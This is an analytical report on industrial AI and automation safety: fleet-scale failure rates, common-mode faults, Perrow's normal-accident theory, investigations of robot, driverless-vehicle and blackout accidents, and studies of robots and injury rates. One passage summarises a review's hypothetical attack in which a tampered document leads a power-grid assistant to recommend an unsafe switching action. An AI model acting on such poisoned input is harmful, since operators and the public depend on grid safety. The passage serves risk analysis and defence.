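### Accidents before a fix

Now suppose a model has a hidden fault that hurts someone once per million operating hours and takes six months to find and correct. Each unit again runs for 4,000 hours a year, and the fault is equally likely to cause harm in any operating hour.

| | 1,000 units | 1 million units |
|---|---|---|
| Operating hours in six months | 2 million | 2 billion |
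| Expected accidents in six months | 2 | 2,000 |
| Average wait for the first accident | 3 months | about 2 hours |

A person working beside one unit is in no more danger in the larger fleet than in the smaller one, and the larger fleet does a thousand times as much work. The extra accidents matter because many are avoidable. If firms first install 1,000 units, then find and correct the fault, the other 999,000 never run with it. The large fleet would need a fix within about four and a half hours to have no more accidents than the small one.

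A fleet of a million units completes the 30-million-hour test after each unit has run for 30 hours, but workers are exposed to the product during the test. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a cyclic dependency, in which only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty that makes deployment hard to justify.

A pilot is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. In a pilot of 1,000 units, the fault in the table has an 86 per cent chance of causing at least one accident within six months. A fault ten times rarer has an 18 per cent chance, so it would probably go undetected in the pilot and then cause about 200 accidents in six months among a million units. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults each occurred on average about once every 5,000 years. Few individual plants would ever notice such a fault,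 but a million continuously running systems would trigger it about 200 times a year.

Bishop and colleagues propose letting a fleet grow only as its safety record allows. They calculate how much longer it can run before the probability of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. In a simplified version, which assumes that every failure rate was equally likely at the start, the probability of t more hours without an accident after T accident-free hours is T/(T + t). After 9 million accident-free hours, the chance of another million without an accident is 90 per cent. A thousand units running around the clock take six weeks to run a million hours, and 100,000 units take ten hours. Bishop and colleagues' own method needs weaker assumptions, but it also gives a fast-growing fleet less calendar time before its next review. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a talk on autonomous vehicles, argues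 that the approach is not a solution because testing without a driver is itself unsafe.

The delay before a fix includes the time people take to recognise that an accident has a common cause. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX worldwide only after a second crash, by which time several hundred people had died. Popov notes that periodic safety reviews are typically a year or more apart, and considers that interval a risk in itself.

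### One model in ten thousand plants

Suppose 10,000 plants each use their own AI system, and each system fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about ten plants fail on an average day, and more than 25 almost never fail on the same day. If all the plants use one model that fails on one day in 1,000, the average is still ten plant failures a day, but all 10,000 plants fail together about once every three years on average, and none fail on the other days.

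If each failure did the same damage regardless of the others, simultaneous failures would be no worse over the long run than the same number spread over time. Usually, though, damage grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures. If ten chemical plants fail at different times, a region can replace each plant's output and send repair crews, but it cannot do this for all ten at once. Even if every plant shuts down safely, hospitals and water companies may run short of chemicals those plants make.

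Using several models reduces the largest possible failure. If ten models are each used in 1,000 plants and fail independently, one group of plants stops about every hundred days. However, models with different names may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of a program and researchers ran a million inputs through them. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

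Butler and Finelli also show why a test record with no joint failures cannot prove that two versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failures. China's thousands of specialised industrial models could therefore share weaknesses that none of their users have noticed. When a plant uses one model to check another, those two models may also share weaknesses.

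*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, calls this "common-mode exposure". It covers 226 sources on frontier AI in critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. Operators can share a model, a cloud service, a document library or an update channel, and tools for listing these dependencies are immature. Only 23 of the sources dealt with failures spreading between systems, and the review describes the evidence as sparse. It supports the mechanism but gives no failure rate to use in the calculation.

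### Perrow and the high-reliability school

The sums treat a failure as one event with one cause. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some of the worst accidents happen when several minor failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. He thought such accidents were inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators don't expect or cannot see. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot interrupt the sequence. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

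According to this theory, extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The theory also holds that complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict, rehearsed procedures. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both.

Perrow classed chemical plants, like nuclear power stations, as dangerous because they were both complex and tightly coupled. He considered mines complex but loosely coupled, and most manufacturing neither complex nor tightly coupled. His theory therefore predicts more trouble from AI in a reactor's controls than on a packing line, unless the AI changes the packing line's complexity or coupling.

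A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which had few accidents although their work was complex and tightly coupled. They found that crews on US Navy aircraft carriers had a way to avoid Perrow's dilemma. The crews normally followed a strict hierarchy, but when flying became intense, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and junior sailors could halt a landing. Crews also trained constantly, checked each other's work and won praise for reporting their own mistakes.

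The dispute is still open. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined near misses with US nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's theory explained them better. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that nobody can measure complexity and coupling precisely, and that most major accidents have ordinary causes such as ignored warnings. A few organisations with clean safety records cannot refute Perrow, for the same reason that a short test cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate.

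AI could push the resin plant further towards Perrow's dangerous group. For example, an optimiser might raise the reactor temperature to save energy while a maintenance model postpones the overhaul of a cooling pump and a scheduling agent fits in a rush order. Even if each system stays within its own limits and has passed its own tests, together they leave a hot reactor with a weak pump and no spare time. AI could also loosen the coupling if an early warning gives the operator an hour to act instead of five minutes. Whether it does depends largely on whether the firm keeps that hour as a margin or uses it to run the plant harder.

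The main example in the review by Thapa and colleagues is a hypothetical attack that fits Perrow's description. An attacker tampers with a document that a power-grid assistant relies on. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, a hurried operator accepts it, and other software reuses the wrong information. The review mostly covers deliberate attacks on frontier systems. Its remedies draw on both schools. Limited permissions, approval gates and ways to undo an action would loosen the coupling, while practice in running a plant without its AI is the kind of training the carrier crews relied on.

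High-reliability theory gives little reassurance about a rapid rollout. The aircraft carriers its researchers studied had money, constant training and crews who knew their equipment well. A large state-owned refinery might match that, but a small manufacturer that buys an AI model with a voucher probably cannot. If the vendor changes the model every month, the manufacturer's staff also have little chance to learn how it fails.

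### When waiting costs more

Delay also harms people when the existing work is dangerous. Suppose a million machines could take over a job that injures three people per million hours. If firms wait six months, people work another 2 billion hours and 6,000 of them are hurt. If firms install the machines at once, with the hidden fault from the earlier example, 2,000 are hurt. If the job instead injures one person per 10 million hours, waiting leads to 200 injuries and immediate installation still leads to 2,000.

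Nobody knows in advance whether the fault exists, so the decision has to allow for its probability. If the old work causes h injuries per million hours, the new system causes b without the fault, and there is a probability p of a fault that adds f more, immediate installation is better on average when

h > b + p × f

If b is 0.1, the chance of a fault is one in four and f is 1, the right-hand side is 0.35. This assumes, in favor of waiting, that six months is enough to find and fix the fault. If nobody runs a pilot or collects reports in that time, the fault will still be there and the delay will have brought no benefit.

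The vendor of a shared model can also correct it everywhere at once, an advantage that the calculation for 10,000 plants leaves out. Suppose 1,000 firms each build their own model for 1,000 machines, and every model has a different hidden fault that hurts someone once per million machine-hours. If it takes an accident to reveal each fault, about 1,000 people are hurt, however quickly the firms respond. If all million machines share one model and the vendor fixes it within a day of the first accident, about 12 people are hurt. Vendors can already do something close to this with vehicles. Popov notes that Waymo recalled its entire robotaxi fleet after an accident in Phoenix.

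A shared model loses this advantage when a fault appears at every site at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. A shared model is therefore better for faults that appear at one site at a time, provided that sites report them and the vendor can act within hours. Separate models protect better against a bad update or a rare condition that reaches every plant on the same day.

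Firms can avoid part of the choice between speed and caution by starting with the most dangerous jobs. Bishop and colleagues name heavy trucks in open-pit mines and self-moving factory cranes among the easier vehicles to assess, because they do limited tasks in protected surroundings. If these machines replace dangerous work, they can prevent injuries while they build up operating hours. The firm forgoes only some energy savings by testing the resin plant's optimiser for six months.

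## What investigations of single accidents found

Accident investigations can show how a machine comes to hurt someone, while hypothetical failure rates can show only how harm grows with the number of machines. Most of the investigations concern robots, driverless vehicles and grid controls that follow fixed rules, and firms are now connecting these kinds of equipment to AI. In many of the accidents, no part of the machine had failed. It carried out its program while a person was somewhere that the designers or operators had assumed would be empty.

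### Factory robots

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, was the first person known to have died in a robot accident. The plant used one-ton machines to fetch parts from storage racks. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that on 25 January 1979 Williams had to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had developed a problem. He climbed to the third level of a rack while the machines were still running, and the arm of one hit him from behind. No one found him for half an hour.

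The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* suggests instead that he went because the robot was too slow. Either way, he was doing by hand a job that the automation had not done. His family argued in court that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million.

Fences do not always keep workers away from robots. In July 1984 a robot at a US die-casting plant pinned an operator against a pole. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* (1984) describes a safety rail with an interlocked gate, but the rail had openings. Posch reports that the operator went in to clean up scrap metal and apparently thought the area behind the robot was safe. The plant relied on training to keep workers from going through the openings. The operator had 15 years' experience and had been warned in training not to go in, but coworkers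 had seen him do it before.

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, recorded another death on 29 March 2018, in a cell with three robots. According to its summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a 63-year-old worker went in to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the robots to confirm, by watching them move, that the problem was gone. Two cycles passed without incident, but during the third the worker entered one robot's pod. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a probe on the jig, the frame that holds the parts.

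Both people knew the robots were running, so a better warning probably wouldn't have helped. OSHA gives no reason for the worker's last step. Robots usually have a slow manual mode for checks like this, in which the arm moves only while the person inside holds down a switch. The summary doesn't mention such a mode, or any device that should have stopped the robot when someone entered its pod.

*작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) describes an accident at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea. A robot palletiser, which stacks products on pallets, developed a fault during a test on 21 September 2026. Staff stopped it, dealt with the fault and told the workers to leave, but a contractor's worker in his forties stayed inside to tidy the products on a pallet. Whoever restarted the machine apparently didn't know he was there, and it crushed his upper body. He died four days later.

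Police and the labour ministry were still investigating a week after the accident, so this account may change. On this account, the worker's safety depended on an announcement and on someone checking that everybody had left. With lockout, his own padlock would have kept the power off even if nobody had made the announcement or checked.

Devices that detect people can leave the same gap. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old on 2 December 2024. He went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. A coworker then reset the machine from the control panel without knowing he was inside. The entrance sensors could detect someone coming in, but not whether he was still there. A padlock or a scanner covering the whole floor could have blocked the reset.

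Regina Elsea, 20, died at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama in 2016 after she entered a stopped robot station to clear a sensor fault and the robot restarted. According to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016), OSHA found that the company had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance.

How much the workers are to blame is disputed. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classed unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of 369 robot accidents that injured people in South Korea. It recommends that risk assessments cover operators' psychology and personal traits as well as physical hazards. But one of its categories of unsafe behaviour, going into dangerous places, describes only the worker's last act. It doesn't explain why the robot had stopped or why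 it was able to start again. At Goseong and in the 2024 accident, somebody else restarted the machine.

Lockout also takes time. If clearing a jam takes one minute and locking out the robot takes five, a worker who clears ten jams in a shift will be tempted to skip the lockout. The firm would probably prevent more accidents by finding out why the robot jams so often than by disciplining that worker.

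### Driverless forklifts and haul trucks

In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), an investigation summary based on preliminary findings, reports that the plant's forklifts stopped and sounded an alarm when a sensor detected an obstacle. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and set off the alarm.

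The investigators believe the coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, and removed a strip of plastic. With its path clear, the forklift resumed automatically and the forks came down on him. The manufacturer's manual required workers to make an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, after which the forklift would have waited for a manual reset. A forklift that waited for a reset after every obstacle would have been safer, but the warehouse had so many loose strips that it would have lost a lot of working time.

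AI could make this kind of accident rarer or more common. Fewer people would go under the forks if a vision model ignored harmless plastic, but more would if the model mistook shadows for pallets, even if the forklift stopped safely each time.

In Western Australia, two driverless haul trucks drove forward as operators were about to climb aboard. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, from the state's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, attributes the near miss to a mistaken belief about why the trucks had stopped. A trailer that provided wireless coverage had failed, and some vehicles lost communications. Staff thought the two trucks had lost communications too and could not drive themselves. They sent the operators to recover the trucks manually and began switching off other vehicles in the area.

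The trucks were still in contact with the control system, which had stopped them by putting a "safety bubble" around nearby vehicles that had lost communications. When somebody switched off the last of those vehicles, the bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into a cab and took control, while the other got out of the way.

From the ground, a truck waiting for an obstruction to clear looks much like one that someone has disabled. The trucks had lights to show the difference, but the operators did not notice them, and the trucks could not detect a person about to board. Staff could also override functions the designers intended as critical safety controls. WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the states in which people can safely approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field.

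Mining Monthly's *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* describes a similar sequence in Queensland. An excavator operator had left the cab after a communication failure and was on the way back when communications returned. A driverless truck hit the excavator before the operator could move its boom out of the way.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a mining collision that did not involve a restart. A night-shift controller sent a driverless truck through an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart could follow the truck's route on equipment in the cart, but didn't realise that the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 kilometres an hour, could not avoid the collision. The driver had minor injuries. The investigators faulted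 the mine's procedures for changing roads in the control system. An AI scheduler that changed routes more often would make this kind of mismatch between the control system and the ground more likely, unless it also kept the people on the ground informed.

Poor visibility and bad weather contributed to other accidents. NSW Resources' *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* found that a bank of excavated material blocked the excavator operator's view, and that the two operators did not establish where all the dozers were when they communicated. Two driverless trucks at a BHP mine lost traction and collided after heavy rain in 2019, but nobody was hurt, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*.

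### How far the maintenance pattern holds

Many of these people were clearing a fault, cleaning a sensor or checking a repair. Similar work appears in a larger set of cases. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched descriptions of fatal work accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths. In 32 of them, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. Twenty-four descriptions mentioned maintenance. Of the 17 that specified the work, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

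South Korean records show a similar pattern for machinery in general. *Analysis of industrial accidents causing through jamming or crushing accidental deaths* (Kim, Lee and Kang, 2021) examined 359 deaths in manufacturing from 2014 to 2018. In 203 of them, the worker was doing non-routine work such as repair, inspection, adjustment or cleaning. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots caused only six of those 203 deaths. The danger of working on a machine that can move is therefore much older than robotics and extends well beyond it. Moon's *Half of 'Kkiim' Accidents Occur During Repair and Maintenance... Inadequate Protective Measures* reports a similar share from the Korean safety agency's review of fatal entrapments, but that review covers some of the same years as the 2021 study, so many of the same deaths probably appear in both.

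| Source | Cases | Share during maintenance or similar work |
|---|---|---|
| Layne | 41 robot-related deaths, US, 1992–2017 | 59% |
| Kim and colleagues | 359 jamming or crushing deaths, South Korean manufacturing, 2014–2018 | 57% |
| Moon | 272 reports of fatal entrapment, South Korean manufacturing, 2016–2019 | About 54% |
| Lee and colleagues | 369 robot accidents with injuries, South Korea, 2009–2019 | 43%, plus 11% during installation or preparation |

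Lee and colleagues classed 46 per cent of their accidents as happening while the robot was in operation, which seems to weaken the pattern. But their examples include removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly, and robots that moved suddenly while someone was dealing with an emergency. Kim and colleagues would probably have counted some of these as non-routine work. The evidence supports a broader pattern than maintenance alone, in which people get hurt when they approach a machine to deal with something unusual.

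The evidence on restarts is weaker. Kim and colleagues found that the main cause of the deaths in non-routine work was that people had not stopped the machine. A gate switch protects against a running machine, whereas a padlock also protects against a restart. Layne did not count the two situations separately. Maintenance appeared in 42 per cent of Layne's case descriptions before 2005 and 73 per cent afterwards, but the later descriptions were also more detailed, so the work may not have become more dangerous.

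These percentages do not measure risk per hour, because Layne had no record of how much time people spent on each kind of work. If people who work around robots spend 2 per cent of their time on maintenance and it accounts for 59 per cent of deaths, an hour of maintenance is about 70 times as dangerous as an hour of other work. If they spend 30 per cent of their time on maintenance, it is only about three times as dangerous.

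The pattern suggests that a factory adding AI to a robot should count how often people enter the cell. As with a trip system, the expected number of accidents is the number of entries multiplied by the chance that the protection fails on each one. A model that halves the number of jams could therefore halve this risk. If a model stops the robot for every slightly crooked drum and doubles the number of entries, the risk could double, even if the robot never starts a dangerous movement by itself.

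### The alarm that failed in Ohio

A control failure in a power grid can affect millions of people far from the equipment. Conventional software, not AI, contributed to the blackout that spread from Ohio across eight US states and into Canada on 14 August 2003. Control room operators mistakenly took a lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy.

The blackout began on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility. One of its power stations shut down unexpectedly, and three of its high-capacity lines later short-circuited on trees it had failed to trim, according to EEPower. Operators normally learned of such events from a program that gave visible and audible alarms, but it had failed without the staff knowing, IT World Canada reports from the official task force's interim findings. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the failure to a bug in software with about four million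 lines of code.

FirstEnergy then lost the Sammis-Star line, which closed a major route for power from eastern into northern Ohio. The electricity shifted onto neighbouring lines, which could not carry it for long, and the failure spread. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. Its operators could have done that only if they had known the system was in trouble.

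*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American electricity industry's reliability body, attributed the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations. It specifically declined to treat a software failure, "the alarm processor failed", as a cause. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) wanted reliability rules to become mandatory, with substantial penalties. NERC has a point, since the alarm failure would have mattered much less if the trees near the power lines had been better trimmed. But investigators who look only for human decisions can miss a technical fault that other companies share.

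A common defence against silent failure is a watchdog, a separate device that raises an alarm when a program stops sending a regular signal. This works less well for a learned model. The leak camera in the resin plant could keep sending its signal every minute while dirt on the lens prevented it from recognising leaks. To detect this, the plant would have to test the whole system periodically, for example by releasing harmless vapour in front of the camera. Too many alarms are also dangerous, as the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery showed.

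### Ninety seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting factors, mostly related to voltage. AI did not cause it.

Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

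Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence of events from the 472-page report. Shortly after noon, two sets of oscillations disturbed the grid. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and therefore absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation and raising the voltage further. Plants producing 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and another 928 megawatts followed within two seconds. The last link to France had been lost by 12:33:24.

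A power plant that disconnects protects its own equipment but can make conditions worse for the next plant, whereas stopping a robot usually makes the people around it safer. The expert panel found that some plants had set their protection to trip below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, and that some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. At several conventional power stations, the settings for supporting voltage seemed to be the manufacturer's defaults. A badly chosen default in a vendor's AI model could likewise cause a common-cause failure.

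Small rooftop solar systems added to the problem. Data from two manufacturers linked rises in voltage to disconnections of these systems, and grid operators mostly could not observe or control the systems. Each was too small to matter alone, but together they noticeably affected the grid. Owners of small AI systems may likewise see no reason to report a failure that is dangerous only when thousands of systems have it at once.

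Operators could not react fast enough to stop the collapse. Spain absorbed reactive power with coils called shunt reactors, which operators had to switch by hand. They had disconnected some minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. EPRG (2026), a set of slides from a Cambridge energy research group, notes that the voltage rise was "not unexpected" and that some automatic equipment was also slow, because its designers had built in delays to avoid unnecessary switching.

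The panel recommended automating the shunt reactors. This supports more automation where events move faster than people can react, although a simple controller that responds to measured voltage could probably do this job without AI. Automatic protection also has to suit the hazard. Both countries' emergency plans disconnected customers as frequency fell, as designed, but the plans were meant for a shortage of generation and could not stop a cascade that high voltage had started.

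The panel described weaknesses that were each tolerable but together caused a disaster, which fits Perrow's view of accidents. But some of them were also the ordinary lapses that Hopkins emphasises. EPRG points out that conventional generators provided less voltage support than required and faced no penalty. The panel also found that the causes closely resembled those of a grid failure in south-east Europe the year before, so other operators already had some warning.

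### Why AI rarely appears in accident records

None of these investigators found that a learned model had contributed to an accident. This may be because learned models rarely contribute to industrial accidents, or because investigators rarely record it when they do. The cases are too few and too varied to show that no such accidents happened in 2025 and 2026.

There are good reasons to expect few cases so far. Most of the robots in Layne's study were traditional machines that ran fixed programs, and the study ended in 2017. Industry still uses learned models mostly for advice or office work, and many of the models that do control equipment have interlocks between them and the moving parts.

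Robot deaths are also rare enough that a small number of AI-controlled robots would be involved in hardly any. Layne's count is about 1.6 deaths a year in the United States. If 5 per cent of robots used a learned model and were as dangerous as the rest, they would be involved in one death about every 13 years. Even if they were five times as dangerous, there would be a 45 per cent chance of no deaths in two years. A short period without deaths is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe.

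The records are also poor. The US coding system that Layne used had no separate code for robots or the software that controls them, so the study relied on keywords. Layne thinks the search probably missed some robot deaths, because it could find only those whose descriptions used the right words. Officials also remove brand names from the descriptions. If the same vendor's model contributed to deaths in Ohio and Texas, a researcher reading those descriptions could not connect them.

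OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" show similar gaps. The list has 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024, with columns for the date, the industry and whether anyone died, but none for software. It includes nine deaths, one of them from natural causes. The list omits an accident on 6 February 2024 in which a palletiser's arm pinned a worker against a column at a cheese manufacturer, although The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine* takes the case from OSHA's files. OSHA's staff may not have classed that palletiser as a robot, or may have added the case later.

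Early robot accidents were similarly easy to overlook. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) described the 1984 die-casting death as the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States, although Williams had died in a robot accident at Ford five years earlier.

Investigators can identify a model's part in an accident when they have the system's data. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the US National Transportation Safety Board examined the car's logs. It found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Without the logs, the investigators could have described the dark road and the inattentive safety driver, but not how the software had classified her.

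An inquiry into an AI accident would need to know which version of the model was running, what data it received, what it recommended or did, and whether anyone had changed it recently. A factory may not keep logs of this, and its vendor may be unwilling to share them. If the vendor updates the model before investigators ask for it, the investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure. Even the Iberian blackout panel, with 49 members and a legal mandate, had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies, according to Modern Power Systems. The panel now wants companies to practise delivering standardised data within 24 hours of a major event.

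Investigations also take time, so many findings on accidents in 2025 and 2026 will not be public yet. ENTSO-E published its final report nearly 11 months after the blackout (*28 April 2025 Blackout*), and Layne's study appeared more than five years after the last death it covered. The main reason AI is absent from the findings on the older deaths is probably that few industrial robots used learned models at the time. The records of recent accidents contain too little detail to tell whether AI played no part or nobody checked.

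Better records of individual accidents would still not show how dangerous AI is compared with the work it replaces. That comparison requires a measure of exposure, such as the hours people spend near the machines, and a comparable figure for workplaces without them. Six deaths involving robots in South Korea could mean that robots are unusually safe, or that far more people work around conveyors than around robots.

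Accident files also leave out the plants where nothing happened. Moon reports that guards were missing in 115 of the 132 fatal entrapments where Korean rules required them. This strongly suggests that guards save lives, but proving it would require showing that guards were missing less often on similar machines with no fatal accidents. If 87 per cent of those machines also lacked guards, the figure would show that the rules were widely neglected, but not whether guards work. The same comparison is missing for AI. An investigator might find that a model failed to recognise a worker before a fatal accident, but would have no record of the times it recognised someone and stopped the machine.

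## Injury statistics from workplaces with robots and driverless vehicles

Unlike accident files, injury rates allow workplaces to be compared, because they divide injuries by hours worked. If a factory with robots records four injuries a year per 100 full-time workers and a similar factory without them records five, the robots may have prevented one. Similar factories are hard to find, but economists have tried to make such comparisons for industrial robots in the United States, Europe and China. Most found fewer injuries where there were more robots, but they disagree about deaths, and the robots they studied mostly ran fixed programs.

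### Separating robots from the firms that buy them

Simply comparing injury rates at firms with and without robots can make robots look safer or more dangerous than they are. Firms that buy robots may be richer than their competitors, with newer machinery and better training, so their injury rates would have been low anyway. Or they may have bought the robots because too many of their workers were getting hurt.

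Economists avoid part of this problem by comparing regions. They estimate a region's exposure to robots by taking the number of robots per 1,000 workers in each industry nationwide and weighting it by that industry's share of local jobs. If carmakers nationwide install 50 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry installs any, a town with 20% of its jobs in carmaking has an exposure of ten robots per 1,000 workers, and a town with 2% has an exposure of one. A single local firm has little influence on these numbers. If injuries fall faster in the first town, robots are a plausible reason.

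National robot purchases can still reflect other factors that affect injuries, such as a boom in car sales that also makes people work faster. Researchers therefore look for an instrumental variable, which is something that affects robot adoption and affects injuries only through that adoption. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, predicted each American region's exposure to robots from robot adoption in nine European countries and the regional distribution of each industry's American jobs in 1970. Carmakers on both continents buy robots as they get better and cheaper, but a safety problem in Ohio does not affect purchases in Denmark.

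The method fails if something else that affects injuries changed at the same time in regions with the same industries. Carmaking is the main worry because it bought far more robots than any other industry, so any other change that made car plants safer would look like an effect of robots. Gihleb and colleagues found no sign that injuries had already been falling between 1996 and 2001 in the places that gained the most robots between 2005 and 2011. Ang and colleagues ran a similar check on American states for 1993 to 1996, with the same result.

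### American factories

Gihleb and colleagues used records that the US regulator OSHA collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year, mainly manufacturers and other industries with many injuries. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure, which ACSH's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health* gives as 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, reduced injuries by 1.17 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16 per cent of the average. The 2022 version of *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* rounds the reduction to 1.2.

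The fall was 28 per cent in manufacturing, and there was no significant change in services, where robots were rare. This supports the view that robots caused the fall, since a general improvement in American workplace safety would have appeared in both sectors.

Most of the improvement was in milder injuries. Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on injuries that kept someone off work. Ang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 33 states from 1996 to 2010. In their data, a 10 per cent increase in robot exposure reduced non-fatal injuries by 0.9 per cent and injuries that led to a transfer or restricted duties by 2.4 per cent, but did not significantly change injuries that led to days off work.

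One likely reason is that robots took over heavy, repetitive work, which often causes strains that still allow a person to do a lighter job. Gihleb and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced the share of people in very physical occupations by about 6 per cent. If so, robots would have less effect on the falls and crushing accidents that keep people at home for weeks.

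The records may also be misleading. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a review of how robotics researchers use the idea of dangerous work, cites estimates that official databases miss up to 70 per cent of occupational injuries. If the missing share is the same with and without robots, the estimated percentage effect of robots on injuries is still correct. The estimate is wrong if reporting changes when robots arrive, for instance because the firm also hires a safety manager who records more minor injuries.

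Accidents serious enough for OSHA to inspect are harder to hide. Li and Singleton (2021), in *The Effect of Industrial Robots on Workplace Safety*, found that one more robot per 1,000 workers cut the rate of workers involved in severe or fatal accidents by 15.1 per cent between 2000 and 2007. Accidents involving machinery or electricity also fell. This study covers very different injuries from the one that found no effect on days off work, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. According to Ang and colleagues, OSHA's inspections covered only accidents that killed someone or put at least three employees in hospital. An accident in which a single worker lost a hand would usually have been missing from the data.

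### Chinese cities and European industries

China's robot stock grew from about 127,000 in 2013 to 757,000 in 2019, while recorded workplace deaths roughly halved. *Robots as Guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes over 70 per cent of the fall in deaths and about two-thirds of the fall in serious accidents to robots. It compares cities by their exposure to robots, much as the American studies compared regions.

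Chinese officials have reasons to under-report accidents, so Luo and colleagues checked the official counts against a household health survey and online searches for terms such as "workplace injury certification". All three measures improved more in cities with more robots. VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025), an earlier account of the same research, adds that the result held after excluding cities where many people work in mining. Job losses explained less than 2 per cent of the effect. Most of the improvement in the household survey came from fewer injuries within the same occupation.

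The direction of the effect is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is hard to believe. If the cities represent the country, the estimate implies that about 630,000 extra robots prevented some 23,000 deaths a year, or one for every 28 robots. According to VoxDev, robots were still rare in mining, and construction was among the less automated industries. It seems more likely that cities with car and electronics factories were also improving in other ways, such as stricter inspection or newer buildings, than that robots alone prevented so many deaths.

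For Europe, De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic (2025), in *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, studied manufacturing from 2011 to 2019. They found fewer injuries and deaths as robots increased, but only in high-tech industries and in countries where workers have strong protection. The size of the effect differs widely between versions of the research:

| | Deaths | Injuries | Increase in robots |
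|---|---|---|---|
| First version | −0.066% | −1.96% | 10% |
| Later version | −4.3% | −3.2% | Not stated |

The second row comes from *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, which Reljic wrote for the International Federation of Robotics, the industry body that also supplies the robot counts in all these studies. The row's figures probably describe the effect of the whole rise in robots over the period. But a larger rise would multiply both effects by a similar amount, so it would not by itself explain why the effect on injuries is 1.6 times as large while the effect on deaths is 65 times as large.

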